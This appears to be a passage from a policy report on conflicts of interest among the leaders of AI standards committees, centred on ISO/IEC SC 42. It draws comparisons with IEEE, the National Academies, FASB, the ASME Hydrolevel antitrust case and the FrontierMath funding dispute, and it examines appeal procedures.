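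The definition does not cover financial interests unrelated to a participant's travel. An academic who owns shares in a developer, but whose university pays the fare, would not have to disclose the shares under the rule on financial support. A separate IEEE policy on conflicts of interest covers participants with governance or spending authority, but most of those who draft and vote have neither.

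In addition to its disclosure rules, IEEE bans dominance, meaning influence strong enough to prevent fair consideration of other views or to delay the work. IEEE standards committees must watch for dominance, whereas a body under ANSI's rules has to act only on a written complaint. If IEEE's standards board finds dominance, the default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominating party as one vote.

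Suppose 40 people vote on a draft that needs 75% approval. Twelve of them work for one developer, and all twelve vote yes. Of the other 28, 19 vote yes and 9 vote no.

| How votes count | Yes | No | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 31 | 9 | 77.5% | passes |
| The developer's 12 votes merged | 20 | 9 | 69.0% | fails |

IEEE can merge the 12 votes only if the voters disclose whom they work for and the board finds dominance. Twelve votes out of 40 would not automatically count as dominance.

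In working groups whose members are organisations rather than individuals, representatives must declare that their organisation is not knowingly funding another participant to influence the vote. This rule addresses a practice that some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described, in which companies pay consultants to join committees. ISO and IEC working groups do not vote, but a convenor who knew the members' affiliations could treat seven colleagues from one organisation as a single voice when judging consensus.

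### Expert committees at the National Academies

A person has a conflict under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, COI, and Independence* if they have a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". The interests of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child also count. A developer's employee who owns shares in the company would almost certainly have a conflict on a committee writing tests for its models, but an academic who had only praised the company would not have one under this part of the policy.

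The Academies make an exception for conflicts they consider unavoidable. They must first establish that no suitable person without a conflict is available. If they then appoint someone with a conflict, they must disclose it when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the committee's report. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest*, an older version of the policy, states that US law also requires them to balance the committee's membership fairly.

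The Academies have not always applied these principles well. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) cites press reports that nine of the 19 members of a panel whose 2011 report called for wider access to pain relief had financial ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that, after complaints about undisclosed industry ties behind a report of that kind and another on genetically modified crops, the Academies agreed to review their conflict-of-interest policy, last updated in 2003, and began noting members' potential conflicts in published reports.

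POGO also criticised the Academies for publishing a report on drug prices without fully explaining the Academies' own financial ties to drug companies. Excluding members with conflicts of interest does not help when the institution itself has the tie. Standards bodies can have such ties too. ISO and IEC allow sponsors to help pay for a committee's meetings, and the only restriction in clause 5.3.1 is that sponsors may not use the meeting to promote their products.

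### Full-time members at the accounting board

American accounting went further. Until 1973, volunteers with full-time jobs at accounting firms or in industry wrote the country's accounting standards, which determine how profitable a company looks. Concern about their independence led to the creation of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), with seven full-time, salaried members, according to the SEC Historical Society. A separate foundation appoints them, and most of its trustees must come from outside public accounting firms. New board members must cut ties with their previous employers.

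The foundation also steers members away from investments that could gain from their decisions, limits their outside roles and monitors them during their term, according to Thomson Reuters' *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress*. Terms last five years, and one member's second term ends in June 2027.

In accounting, as in safety testing, the rules affect how good the companies that must follow them look, and those companies employ many of the people who understand the rules. FASB can still recruit those people, provided they leave their jobs. A former finance director may still sympathise with finance directors, and may hope to work for one again. The model also needs money. FASB can afford seven salaries because every listed American company uses its standards, and a fee on those companies helps to fund it. SC 42 has far more experts, and ISO and IEC do not pay most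 of them.

### Whether ties change recommendations

The best evidence on whether commercial ties influence committees comes from medicine. In a Cochrane review published in December 2020, Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues compared how often documents recommended a drug or device when their authors had financial conflicts of interest and when they had none. A risk ratio above 1 means that the documents with conflicts recommended the drug or device more often.

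| Type of document | Documents analysed | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

A ratio of 1.26 would mean that if 40 of 100 documents without conflicts favoured a drug, about 50 of 100 with conflicts would too. For guidelines and advisory reports, the two types closest to a standard, the intervals include 1, so neither result alone rules out chance. The combined result is stronger evidence against chance, but it includes opinion pieces, which don't need a committee's agreement.

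The studies were observational, and the reviewers warn that other differences between the groups may explain part of the association. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, in which case the favourable opinion came before the payment. A favourable recommendation may also be correct. On the other hand, the studies would have counted authors who hid their ties as having no conflicts, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

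It is hard to say how much of this carries over to SC 42. A salary is usually a stronger tie than a consulting fee, which suggests a larger effect, but a standard also has to pass a ballot of countries, which could limit that effect. The review makes it reasonable to expect that financial ties matter, but a committee cannot use it to estimate how far a convenor's employer is likely to shift a threshold.

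### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer's undisclosed role in a test has also caused a dispute in AI. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, previously unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper. Some mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI was paying for them.

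The matter became widely known in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access to much of the data until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

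Epoch then published a fuller account, which said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Both the model and the set of problems differed from those in OpenAI's December test, so the score is not evidence of cheating.

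For a later, harder set, Epoch withheld 20 problems from OpenAI. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved ten of those 20 but only five of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, the model would probably have done better on those. But the numbers are small, and the two groups may not have been equally difficult.

So there is no good evidence that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. The harm was that people who read the 25% figure in December had little reason to ask about access, and contributors could not choose whether to work on a project OpenAI was funding. Epoch was not writing a standard, so no standards body's rules applied to it, but under a rule like IEEE's, its contract would not have excused its failure to disclose the tie. The withheld problems are arguably a better remedy than disclosure, because they let Epoch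 check whether the tie had an effect instead of leaving readers to guess.

### Would strict rules exclude the people who know most?

The usual objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that panels lose expertise. IAFNS's *How Experts Are Chosen to Inform Public Policy* warns that in nutrition science, ever stricter policies may bar "the most experienced and knowledgeable" scientists from expert panels. IAFNS has food company members, so it has a stake in the question, but its argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

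The case for including experts with conflicts of interest is probably stronger for AI than for nutrition. Developers' staff have tested the most advanced models at scale, often before anyone outside the company could use them, and they know which tests their own models have learned to pass. A committee without them might write a procedure that seems sound but fails the first time it is used on a real system. A broad definition of conflicts would also exclude people outside the companies, since universities accept research money from developers and independent testers depend on developers for access.

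One reply is that a committee can hear from people without giving them a seat. A developer's engineer could present test results, answer questions and comment on drafts while others decided what to write. ISO and IEC working groups can already invite a guest to two meetings. But much of the useful knowledge comes out during drafting, when someone notices that a sentence will not work, and a guest who has already left cannot contribute it.

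The National Academies' exception answers the objection more directly, because it admits a person with a conflict when nobody else is suitable. It also usefully requires somebody to look for an alternative first. Nobody has to do this before appointing an expert to SC 42, so the claim that only developers' staff have the necessary knowledge goes untested. An obvious place to look would be government institutes such as AISI, which now employ people who evaluate advanced models. The exception could also become routine, since a committee in a hurry will judge many conflicts to be unavoidable.

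A stricter rule could apply only to a committee's leaders. SC 42 had 12 convenors in October 2024, who together with its chair held 13 leading posts in a committee of more than 800 experts. If it barred developers' employees from only those 13 posts, it would keep nearly all of its expertise. The EU similarly set independence rules for the chairs who led the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. SC 42 could also include project leaders and editors, but it might then have trouble finding enough willing people.

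A disclosure rule excludes only experts who refuse to say who pays them. It would have to cover clients and shareholdings to reveal ties that colleagues could not already guess, and it lets people with conflicts keep their roles. That seems acceptable for ordinary members of a working group, because other members can argue against them. It is less satisfactory for a convenor, who decides when the discussion ends.

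Barring developers' employees from leading posts would also cost money, because their employers would no longer pay for their time. National Bodies or governments would have to fund perhaps a dozen part-time posts. This would cost far less than a full-time board like FASB, but the Directives do not provide for it.

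## Chairs with ties to commercial developers

A committee has to decide which ties to developers it is worried about before it bars their employees from its leading posts. Employment is the most obvious tie, but a chair may also own a developer's shares, advise it for a fee, let it pay for travel, or work for a firm that developers hire to test their models. These ties affect different parts of a standard, and some give chairs opposing incentives.

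### What each tie could affect

| Tie | Choices it could affect most | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Employment by a developer | Pass thresholds, attempts per question, testers' access to the model | Tests that the employer's models pass, or that rivals' models fail |
| Shares in a developer | Pass thresholds, what a test report must publish | Results that do not alarm investors |
| Consultancy for a developer | Whatever the client wants advice on | Depends on the client, and may change with the next contract |
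| Sponsorship of travel or meetings | Which projects come first | The sponsor's priorities |
| Work for a firm that sells AI testing | How often tests take place, who may run them, which methods count | More testing, by methods the firm sells |

Employment is usually the strongest of these ties, because the chair could lose their entire income. It can favour a strict test as well as a lenient one, since a developer that has spent heavily on safeguards may want a test that rivals who spent less would fail.

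Whether a chair's shares in a developer create a serious conflict of interest depends largely on how much they are worth. If a failed test cut the developer's share price by 5%, a chair with $10,000 of shares would lose $500, too little to be worth risking a reputation for. A chair who was an early employee and holds $4 million of shares would lose $200,000. That person might now work at a university, so a list of chairs' current employers would not reveal the tie.

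A testing firm earns more when a standard requires more testing. Suppose it charges $50,000 per test and a developer releases six versions of a model a year. A standard that requires an independent test of every version is worth up to $300,000 a year to the firm, compared with $50,000 if one test a year is enough. But developers choose which firm to hire, and may prefer one with a reputation for passing its customers, so the firm's interest in strict tests is much less clear than its interest in frequent ones. Testing firms are also represented in SC 42 through their trade association, the TIC Council, which ISO lists as a category C liaison.

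### The boiler case

An American dispute about boilers shows how committee leaders can use their posts to harm an employer's competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that publishes technical codes. Its boiler code was voluntary in principle, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge glass, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

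According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. M&M's device used a float that dropped with the water level. Hydrolevel, a newer company, sold a fixed probe with a short time delay, so that surges and bubbles would not cut off the fuel unnecessarily. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

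One of M&M's vice presidents, John James, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The conglomerate ITT controlled Hartford and bought M&M within the year.

In April 1971 James and M&M's head of sales, Eugene Mitchell, had dinner with Hardin at a Chicago hotel, according to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a case study for engineering students. M&M then wrote to ASME to ask whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James drafted the letter and Hardin suggested changes. It went out under Mitchell's name and did not mention Hydrolevel.

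W. Bradford Hoyt, the ASME employee who received the letter, followed the normal routine and passed it to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, for an answer. Hardin, who had helped to write the letter, then replied to it. ASME's procedures let him do so without consulting the subcommittee, as long as he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication".

Hoyt signed the reply without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME's stationery on 29 April. The reply warned that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. But an installer could place the device high enough to stop the fuel in time despite the delay. M&M told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

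Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had succeeded Hardin as chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion of the complaint, according to Texas A&M University, but he reported its recommendation to the main committee and suggested the warning that ended ASME's new letter. In that June 1972 letter, ASME accepted that the code did not prohibit time delays, but Hydrolevel still struggled to sell its device.

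After the Wall Street Journal described Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, ASME investigated. It did not discover that James had helped write the original letter, and it concluded that its officials had acted properly. James revealed his part the following year in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, and Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, the company sold everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

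### Why the society had to pay

M&M's owner settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial because its leaders believed it had gained nothing from the scheme and should not answer for volunteers who had acted for themselves. The jury found against ASME, and in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld its liability by six to three.

Five justices held that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations that its agents commit with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders have reason to believe the agents are acting for it. The body need not have approved the violation or benefited from it. The majority reasoned that if liability depended on approval, ASME would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees did, and that only ASME could change its own procedures. Chief Justice Burger did not accept this rule but agreed with the result because the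 jury had already found that ASME had ratified or adopted its officials' conduct.

The dissenters feared that damages on this scale would cripple non-profit bodies. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and a fraudulent answer to one of them had exposed the whole society to liability. The first award was $7.5 million, after the damages were tripled under the law. An appeals court found the damages excessive, and the case settled for $4.75 million after a retrial, according to Texas A&M University. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011), by ASCE's general counsel, gives the final figure as $4.5 million.

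ASME changed its procedures. It required at least five people, instead of two, to review each interpretation before its release, and it began publishing the replies. Its letterhead for interpretations included a notice that recipients could appeal. Staff and committee volunteers had to sign a pledge to follow new guidelines on conflicts of interest, and every committee had to review its own work every two years.

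A register of employers would not have been enough to prevent the scheme. It would have exposed James's tie to M&M, but Hardin worked for an insurer whose owner did not yet own M&M. Hoyt needed to know that Hardin had helped to write the letter. If Hardin had told him, Hoyt could have sent the letter to someone else.

The court's footnotes also contain rare evidence of how an employer viewed a committee post. In a November 1973 memo, an M&M executive recommended keeping James on and said a major reason the company was doing well was his success in getting code writers to "legislate" for its products. One company's memo cannot show that such thinking is common, and the majority assumed that most ASME officials served without concern for their employers' interests.

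The same thing could happen with a standard on testing AI. Suppose a published standard requires "an appropriate number of attempts" per test question, and a developer asks the committee whether a rival's single-attempt results comply. If the convenor who answers also helped write the inquiry, the rival could lose customers before anyone else on the committee sees the reply.

### The affiliations of SC 42's chair

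Wael Diab was working for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, when SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. A March press release about the Industrial Internet Consortium listed him as a senior director at Huawei Technologies, and *IEC claims it has established the ‘first’ international AI standards committee* (Price, 2018) gave the same position in May. Price was writing for the IEC, so one of SC 42's two parent organisations published Diab's tie to Huawei within weeks of the meeting.

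According to an undated IIC biography, Diab chaired SC 42 while representing Huawei at the consortium, and had earlier held senior posts at Cisco and Broadcom. By May 2022 he was a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, with a title covering standardisation and strategy for AI and connected devices (Chakraborty, 2022, *Looking at the Intersection of AI and IIoT*).

The secretariat's later interview with him, ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), does not name an employer. Neither does Asia Tech x Singapore's *Wael William Diab*, a conference biography from after September 2023, though it mentions more than 25 years of executive experience at Fortune 500 companies. A reader of these two profiles could not tell whether SC 42's chair still worked for a developer, or for any company.

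Official descriptions of the chair have tended to give his country rather than the company he worked for. Slides by Diab (2019) list him as "Wael William Diab (United States)", as does the resolution that appointed him. His country reveals little about his commercial interests, because Diab was working for a Chinese company even though he was American and his committee had an American secretariat.

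Many Western governments and companies believe that Huawei gains undue influence when its employees hold leading posts in standards bodies. This concern is about standards bodies in general, and Diab's employment is not evidence that he favoured the company while he was chair.

In the ANSI interview, Diab described participation in SC 42 as broad. He said that thirty-five countries had voted on the draft of its terminology standard, and that academics, regulators, ethicists and people with legal backgrounds had worked on it alongside technologists. He thought it made sense for those who use and regulate AI to join its developers in the work. A varied membership makes it harder for one company to get its way, but the interview does not mention chairs' employers.

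### Convenors, editors and heads of delegation

SC 42 runs public workshops and publishes the speakers' biographies. The table draws on ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June* and the later *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June*. It gives people's positions at the time of each workshop, and some have since changed.

| Person | Role | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Cotton | Convenor, foundational standards | Own firm; retired from Microsoft in 2017 |
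| David Boyd | Convenor, data | No employer given; long career on US government systems |
| Fumihiro Maruyama | Convenor, use cases | AIST, a Japanese research institute; formerly Fujitsu |
| Adam L Smith | Convenor and project leader | Chief technology officer, Dragonfly |
| Marta Janczarski | Editor, AI management systems | Microsoft |
| Peter Deussen | Editor, AI risk management and impact assessment | Microsoft |
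| Arnault Ioualalen | Editor, 24029 series | Chief executive, Numalis |
| Susanne Kuch | Project leader, rules for certifiers | DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body |
| John Calhoon | Head of the US delegation | Microsoft |

None of the four convenors named a large developer as a current employer. Two of the four people listed only as editors or project leaders worked for Microsoft, as did the head of the American delegation. Deussen also co-chaired DIN's AI committee. Workshop speakers are not a representative sample of SC 42's leaders, but a rule that covered only chairs and convenors would have missed every current tie to Microsoft in the table.

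Smith is almost certainly the Adam Leon Smith who convenes Joint Working Group 2, which is responsible for the 42119 series on testing AI. His biography describes him as an author on AI, quality and testing. It shows that he worked at Dragonfly, a private company, but does not explain what Dragonfly sells or whether it would gain from any particular test method.

Ioualalen co-founded Numalis, whose software uses formal methods (mathematical proof) to validate the robustness of AI algorithms. He also edits the 24029 series, which is about the robustness of neural networks. A standard that called for proof rather than ordinary testing would probably increase demand for such software. But his experience building these tools also makes him an obvious choice as editor, and SC 42 might struggle to find someone with the same knowledge and no product to sell. His biography openly states both roles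 and is not evidence that he favoured his own product.

A developer's employee can also lead an organisation that takes part in SC 42's work. Peter Mattson, a senior staff engineer at Google, was president of the industry consortium MLCommons, one of SC 42's category A liaisons.

### When a chair changes employer

Leaders sometimes change jobs mid-term. At the earlier workshop, Rohit Israni was a director at Intel and chaired the American mirror committee for SC 42. At the later one, he still chaired the committee but had left Intel and was running CertientAI, a company he had founded. The ISO and IEC rules on chairs do not govern the committee post, which belongs to INCITS. A similar move by the chair of an international committee would be harder to deal with.

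Suppose a professor chairs an ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI testing for a term from January 2027 to December 2029. In March 2028 she becomes head of safety at a developer. The subcommittee is drafting an International Standard based on a test method this developer invented, in which one model questions another. In June she has to decide whether there is enough agreement to send the draft to its enquiry vote.

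Under ISO's code of conduct, the chair should declare the conflict and manage it appropriately. The Directives' clauses on chairs do not specify whom she must tell. It would be sensible to tell the committee manager, who can inform the P-members, and she should also tell the secretariat that nominated her. Annex L required the secretariat to consider her current role when it chose her, but clause 1.8 does not require a new vote when that role changes. In an IEEE working group, she would have to disclose the change at the next meeting.

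Several people could then act, though each has limited power:

- The professor can resign or hand over the draft. A vice-chair may not take over the chair's responsibilities, so she and the members would have to agree on a stand-in.
- The secretariat can ask her to resign, but clause 1.8 gives it no procedure for removing her.
- Two P-members who object to moving the draft forward can force a discussion at a meeting. Unless she steps aside, she will chair that meeting.
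- Anyone who takes part can report an undeclared conflict under the codes of conduct. If she has declared it, they would have to argue that she managed it badly.
- National Bodies can vote against the draft or appeal.

If nobody acts, the professor keeps her powers. In June, after consulting the committee manager and the project leader, she will decide whether objections to her employer's method amount to sustained opposition. If she sends the draft out in July, National Bodies will finish their 12-week vote in the autumn, before the central office has to ask the secretariat about her next term. That deadline falls in about December, nine months after she changed jobs.

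Members could probably mention her new job in public, but clause 5.7 would stop them from describing how she handled the objections in June, which is what outsiders would most want to know.

The outcome might be different if the professor were a convenor, because the committee appoints its convenors and can replace them. A convenor's new job could matter more than a chair's for a Technical Specification, such as the parts of the 42119 series on red teaming and generative AI, because the convenor may be the only person who judges consensus before the final vote.

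A short amendment to the Directives could solve much of this. It could require chairs and convenors to tell the P-members within, say, 30 days when they change employers, and let the members decide whether someone else should handle a particular draft. ISO and IEC would not have to judge whether the tie had influenced anyone, which is hard to prove and unpleasant to allege.

### The case for chairs with ties

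Hoke argues that it is ethical and valuable to society for people with a personal interest in a standard to sit on its committee, if the interests are equally balanced, everyone discloses their own, and all work in good faith towards a fair document. This is a good argument for letting a developer's engineer join a working group, where someone from a rival company or a consumer group can argue back. It is less convincing for a chair, because a committee normally has only one, so nobody in the same post can provide the balance.

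Expertise helps a chair spot delaying tactics, which is another argument for chairs with ties to developers. But the working group needs that expertise more, because it writes the text. If the chair doesn't understand a dispute about sampling, the project leader can explain it. The chair needs to know enough to notice when the explanation is one-sided, but people from universities, test laboratories and government institutes can know that much too.

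A chair who works for a developer may also be able to persuade colleagues to share data that the committee needs, for example on whether repeated attempts at the same question are independent. But other developers might be less willing to send their failure rates to a committee led by a competitor's employee.

The most practical argument for letting employees of large companies chair committees is that the job takes a lot of time, which their employers are willing to pay for. In 2022 Diab told ANSI that SC 42 was adding about ten projects a year, with more than 50 National Bodies and over 50 liaisons. Unless someone else funds the post, a committee that rejects these employees may end up with an independent chair who has no time to read the drafts.

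### The case against

A chair's influence is harder to contest than an engineer's argument in a working group because much of it comes through procedural decisions. For example, a chair may decide that two countries' objections do not amount to sustained opposition. That decision may be correct, but members usually cannot tell whether the interests of the chair's employer affected it, and the chair may not be able to tell either.

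ASME's experience also suggests that standards bodies may be poor at finding misconduct by their own officers. Its investigation missed James's role, which came out only in the Senate. A rule that prevents conflicts of interest is more dependable than one that relies on colleagues to investigate misconduct afterwards.

A chair's tie to a developer can weaken trust in a standard even if the chair has been completely fair. Suppose a committee chaired by a developer's employee has good technical reasons to allow harmful answers on 5% of prompts instead of 1%. Critics will suspect that the company wanted the higher limit. If the committee's minutes are confidential, that suspicion will be hard to disprove, and the chair cannot use the minutes to defend themselves.

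People without commercial ties can also have a stake in a standard, and critics who treat them all as neutral overstate the case. A professor may want the standard to adopt the method they are known for, and a civil servant may want to please a minister. These interests should be disclosed too. But a developer stands to gain or lose directly when its own products pass or fail, which is a good reason to apply stricter rules to its employees.

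### Co-chairs, recusal and waiting periods

SC 42 already shares some leadership posts. Harm Ellens described himself as co-chair of its working group on trustworthiness, and Phil Isaak was co-convenor of a group shared with the subcommittee on data centres, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. A committee with two chairs could pair a developer's employee with an academic and require both to agree before declaring consensus. ISO and IEC would have to change their rules to give a second person the chair's powers.

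Two leaders do not necessarily check each other, though. The chairman and vice-chairman of ASME's subcommittee came from different companies but worked together, and within a year the same conglomerate controlled both their employers. A rule on co-chairs would therefore need to account for who owns each employer, as IEEE does when ownership could matter. Requiring both chairs to agree would also let either of them delay a draft, which is a serious problem when the project has a deadline.

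Recusal on named items has fewer drawbacks and deals more directly with a case like the professor's. At the start of each meeting, the chair would list the drafts that particularly affect their employer, and someone chosen by the members would lead the work on them. The stand-in would need all the chair's powers over those drafts, including setting the comment period and judging consensus, because a chair who withdraws only partly can still influence the outcome. In 1972, James kept out of the discussion but still carried its result to the main committee and helped to write the reply.

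It is hard to decide which drafts a chair with ties to a developer should step aside from. A draft about a method that the chair's employer invented is a clear case. But a general standard on testing chatbots affects every developer, and a chair who stepped aside from all such work would have little left to do. For those standards, a committee has to either accept a known tie or find another chair.

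A waiting period would keep someone from taking the chair for a year or two after leaving a developer. This would allow time for loyalties to weaken and unfinished business to end, but it would not resolve a conflict created by shares the person had kept. It could also exclude useful people. Cotton retired from Microsoft in 2017 and became the first convenor of SC 42's group on foundational standards, so a two-year wait would have ruled him out.

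The opposite move, in which a chair leaves to join a developer, may be the greater risk, because a chair who hopes for a job has a reason to please the future employer before anyone can see a tie. A waiting period after leaving the post would address that, but ISO and IEC do not employ their chairs and would have trouble enforcing it. They could more easily ask chairs to declare when they are negotiating for a job. American law already treats such negotiations as a financial interest for federal officials. In the professor's case, the members would then have known about the developer before she accepted its offer.

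## Appeals against committee decisions

A country's National Body can appeal under clause 6 of the ISO/IEC Directives if it thinks a committee has misjudged consensus or mishandled a conflict of interest. Only National Bodies have this right, so an expert, a developer or a campaign group has to persuade one to appeal on their behalf.

SC 42 came under this clause only with the 2026 edition, which ISO (2026) announced for 1 July. Before that, SC 42 followed the separate appeals rules that ISO/IEC issued for JTC 1.

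### Who can appeal, and on what grounds

Clause 6.1.1 gives the right of appeal to "National Bodies", but clause 6.1.2 allows "a P-member" to challenge a committee's action or inaction, and the later steps mention only P-members. An observer country therefore probably can't appeal. Liaison organisations such as Consumers International have no right of appeal, even when the committee's leaders have accepted that the organisation's opposition is sustained.

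A P-member can argue that the committee broke the Directives or the organisations' statutes. It can also argue that the committee acted against the interests of international trade, or of "such public factors as safety, health or environment". A country could therefore claim that a 5% limit on harmful answers endangers the public, even if the committee followed every procedure.

Clause 6.1.3 makes such an appeal harder when it concerns a project proposal, a committee draft, an enquiry draft or a final draft International Standard. The appeal must then raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. The clause doesn't define either test. A dispute over whether a limit should be 5% or 1% looks like an ordinary technical disagreement, but an objection to setting any limit without evidence might count as a question of principle. The list omits draft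 Technical Specifications, possibly by oversight, so an appeal over the final ballot on Part 8, the generative AI project, may not have to meet either test.

Clause 6 allows appeals only against decisions by subcommittees, technical committees and the boards above them, not against a working group or its convenor. A National Body that objects to how a convenor closed a discussion would have to ask the committee to correct it, and then appeal if the committee refused. Appeals are due within eight weeks of "the decision in question", so a formal refusal would also set the deadline. The deadline is otherwise hard to apply when the complaint is that no decision was made.

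### The route from SC 42

An appeal against an SC 42 decision goes to the secretariat of its parent committee, JTC 1, with a copy to the chief executive. The secretariat must inform JTC 1's P-members and take "immediate action" to obtain their decision, by correspondence or at a meeting. ANSI runs the secretariats of both committees, so the National Body that nominates SC 42's chair also handles appeals against decisions the chair took. According to ISO, JTC 1's chair for 2027–2029 is also an ANSI nominee. The P-members decide the appeal and ANSI only administers it, but an appellant might reasonably want another body to administer it.

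Clause 6 does not require a National Body with a stake in the dispute to abstain. BSI, for example, supplied both convenors of Joint Working Group 2, which drafts the 42119 series, and could vote on an appeal about that group's work. Many of the other voters will already have supported the decision in SC 42. JTC 1's delegates may be different people from SC 42's, which gives them some independence from the original decision, but they represent the same National Bodies.

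If JTC 1 backs SC 42, the P-member can appeal to the technical management board. The chief executive has four weeks to consult and forward the appeal with comments. The board takes it up at its next meeting, where it must treat the parties equally and let them present their arguments by video or phone. After that, the P-member can appeal to the council board (the ISO Council or the IEC Board), whose decision is final.

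JTC 1 belongs to both ISO and IEC, each of which has its own chief executive, management board and council. Clause 6 does not specify which organisation should hear an appeal from a joint committee. Under clause 1.3.1.2, one organisation has administrative responsibility for such a committee, which would make that organisation's board the natural choice. In 2008, however, both boards voted on appeals from JTC 1. If they did so again and disagreed, clause 6 would not resolve the disagreement. A careful National Body would ask both chief executives where to send its appeal before filing it.

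### How long an appeal can take

The fixed limits for an appeal that goes all the way to the council board add up to 44 weeks.

| Step | Limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| P-member appeals to JTC 1 | 8 weeks | 8 |
| JTC 1 decides | no fixed limit | 8 |
| P-member appeals to the technical management board | 8 weeks | 16 |
| Chief executive forwards the appeal | 4 weeks | 20 |
| Board takes up the appeal at its next meeting | no fixed limit | 20 |
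| P-member appeals to the council board | 8 weeks | 28 |
| Chief executive forwards the appeal | 4 weeks | 32 |
| Council board decides | 12 weeks | 44 |

The appellant controls 24 of those weeks. A National Body that filed its papers the day after each decision could cut the fixed time to about 20 weeks.

The two waits with no time limit could be longer than either figure indicates. JTC 1 meets in May and November, so an appeal that had to wait for a plenary might be delayed by 26 weeks. If the management board met three times a year, the appeal could wait another 17 weeks for its next meeting. On those assumptions, a slow appeal would take 87 weeks, or about 20 months.

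The most capable AI model changes much more often. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change about six times during a 44-week appeal and two or three times during a 20-week one.

The comparison is loose because an appeal concerns a standard, not a model. A good rule for counting harmful answers might last for years, but a threshold or elicitation method chosen for current models is more likely to be out of date by the time the council board rules on the appeal.

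### What happens to the draft in the meantime

Under clause 6.5, work on a contested draft continues "up to and including the approval stage", so National Bodies keep commenting and voting while the appeal is pending. The clause does not mention publication, but the natural reading is that ISO and IEC do not publish the document until the appeal is over.

This stops a single country from halting a project by filing an appeal. It also helps the project meet its 36-month deadline for reaching the approval stage, since a 44-week halt would use up more than a quarter of that time. But it puts the appellant at a disadvantage, because by the time the management board hears the case, two thirds of the countries voting may already support the contested text, and a board of standards officials will be reluctant to undo that.

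The problem is worse for a Technical Specification such as Part 8. Its final ballot lasts eight weeks, as long as the period for filing an appeal. If the convenors declared consensus and the ballot opened immediately, the draft could pass its only mandatory vote before the first appeal was due. Clause 6.5 also refers to the approval stage of an International Standard, so it is unclear where work on a Technical Specification would have to pause.

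### The appeals over Office Open XML

In 2008, four countries tried to overturn JTC 1's approval of Microsoft's document format as the standard ISO/IEC 29500. Microsoft had developed the format for its Office programs, and Ecma International, an industry standards body, had submitted it to JTC 1's fast track. A rival, the Open Document Format, had been an ISO standard since 2006. Having its own ISO standard would help Microsoft win government contracts, according to Mail & Guardian's *SA fights against Microsoft document-format standard* (2008).

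Between the failed ballot of September 2007 and the successful revote of March 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with the comments. Ecma had proposed about a thousand responses, and the delegates settled most of them in a written vote without discussing them one by one.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of OOXML as an ISO/IEC standard, mainly on procedural grounds. South Africa argued that countries had voted on inadequate information after a badly run meeting. *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals* (Mackie, 2008) reports doubts about whether members had enough time to see the final revisions before voting, or had seen them at all. NISO's *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML* (2008) also describes the appeals as a challenge to the fast-track process.

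In July the heads of ISO and IEC answered each ground of appeal in a paper to the two management boards and recommended taking the appeals no further, according to *ISO TMB Recommends Rejection of OOXML Appeals*. They concluded that JTC 1 had followed its directives and that the National Bodies' votes had decided the outcome. For each appeal, board members could then choose to drop it or set up a conciliation panel, according to *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals*.

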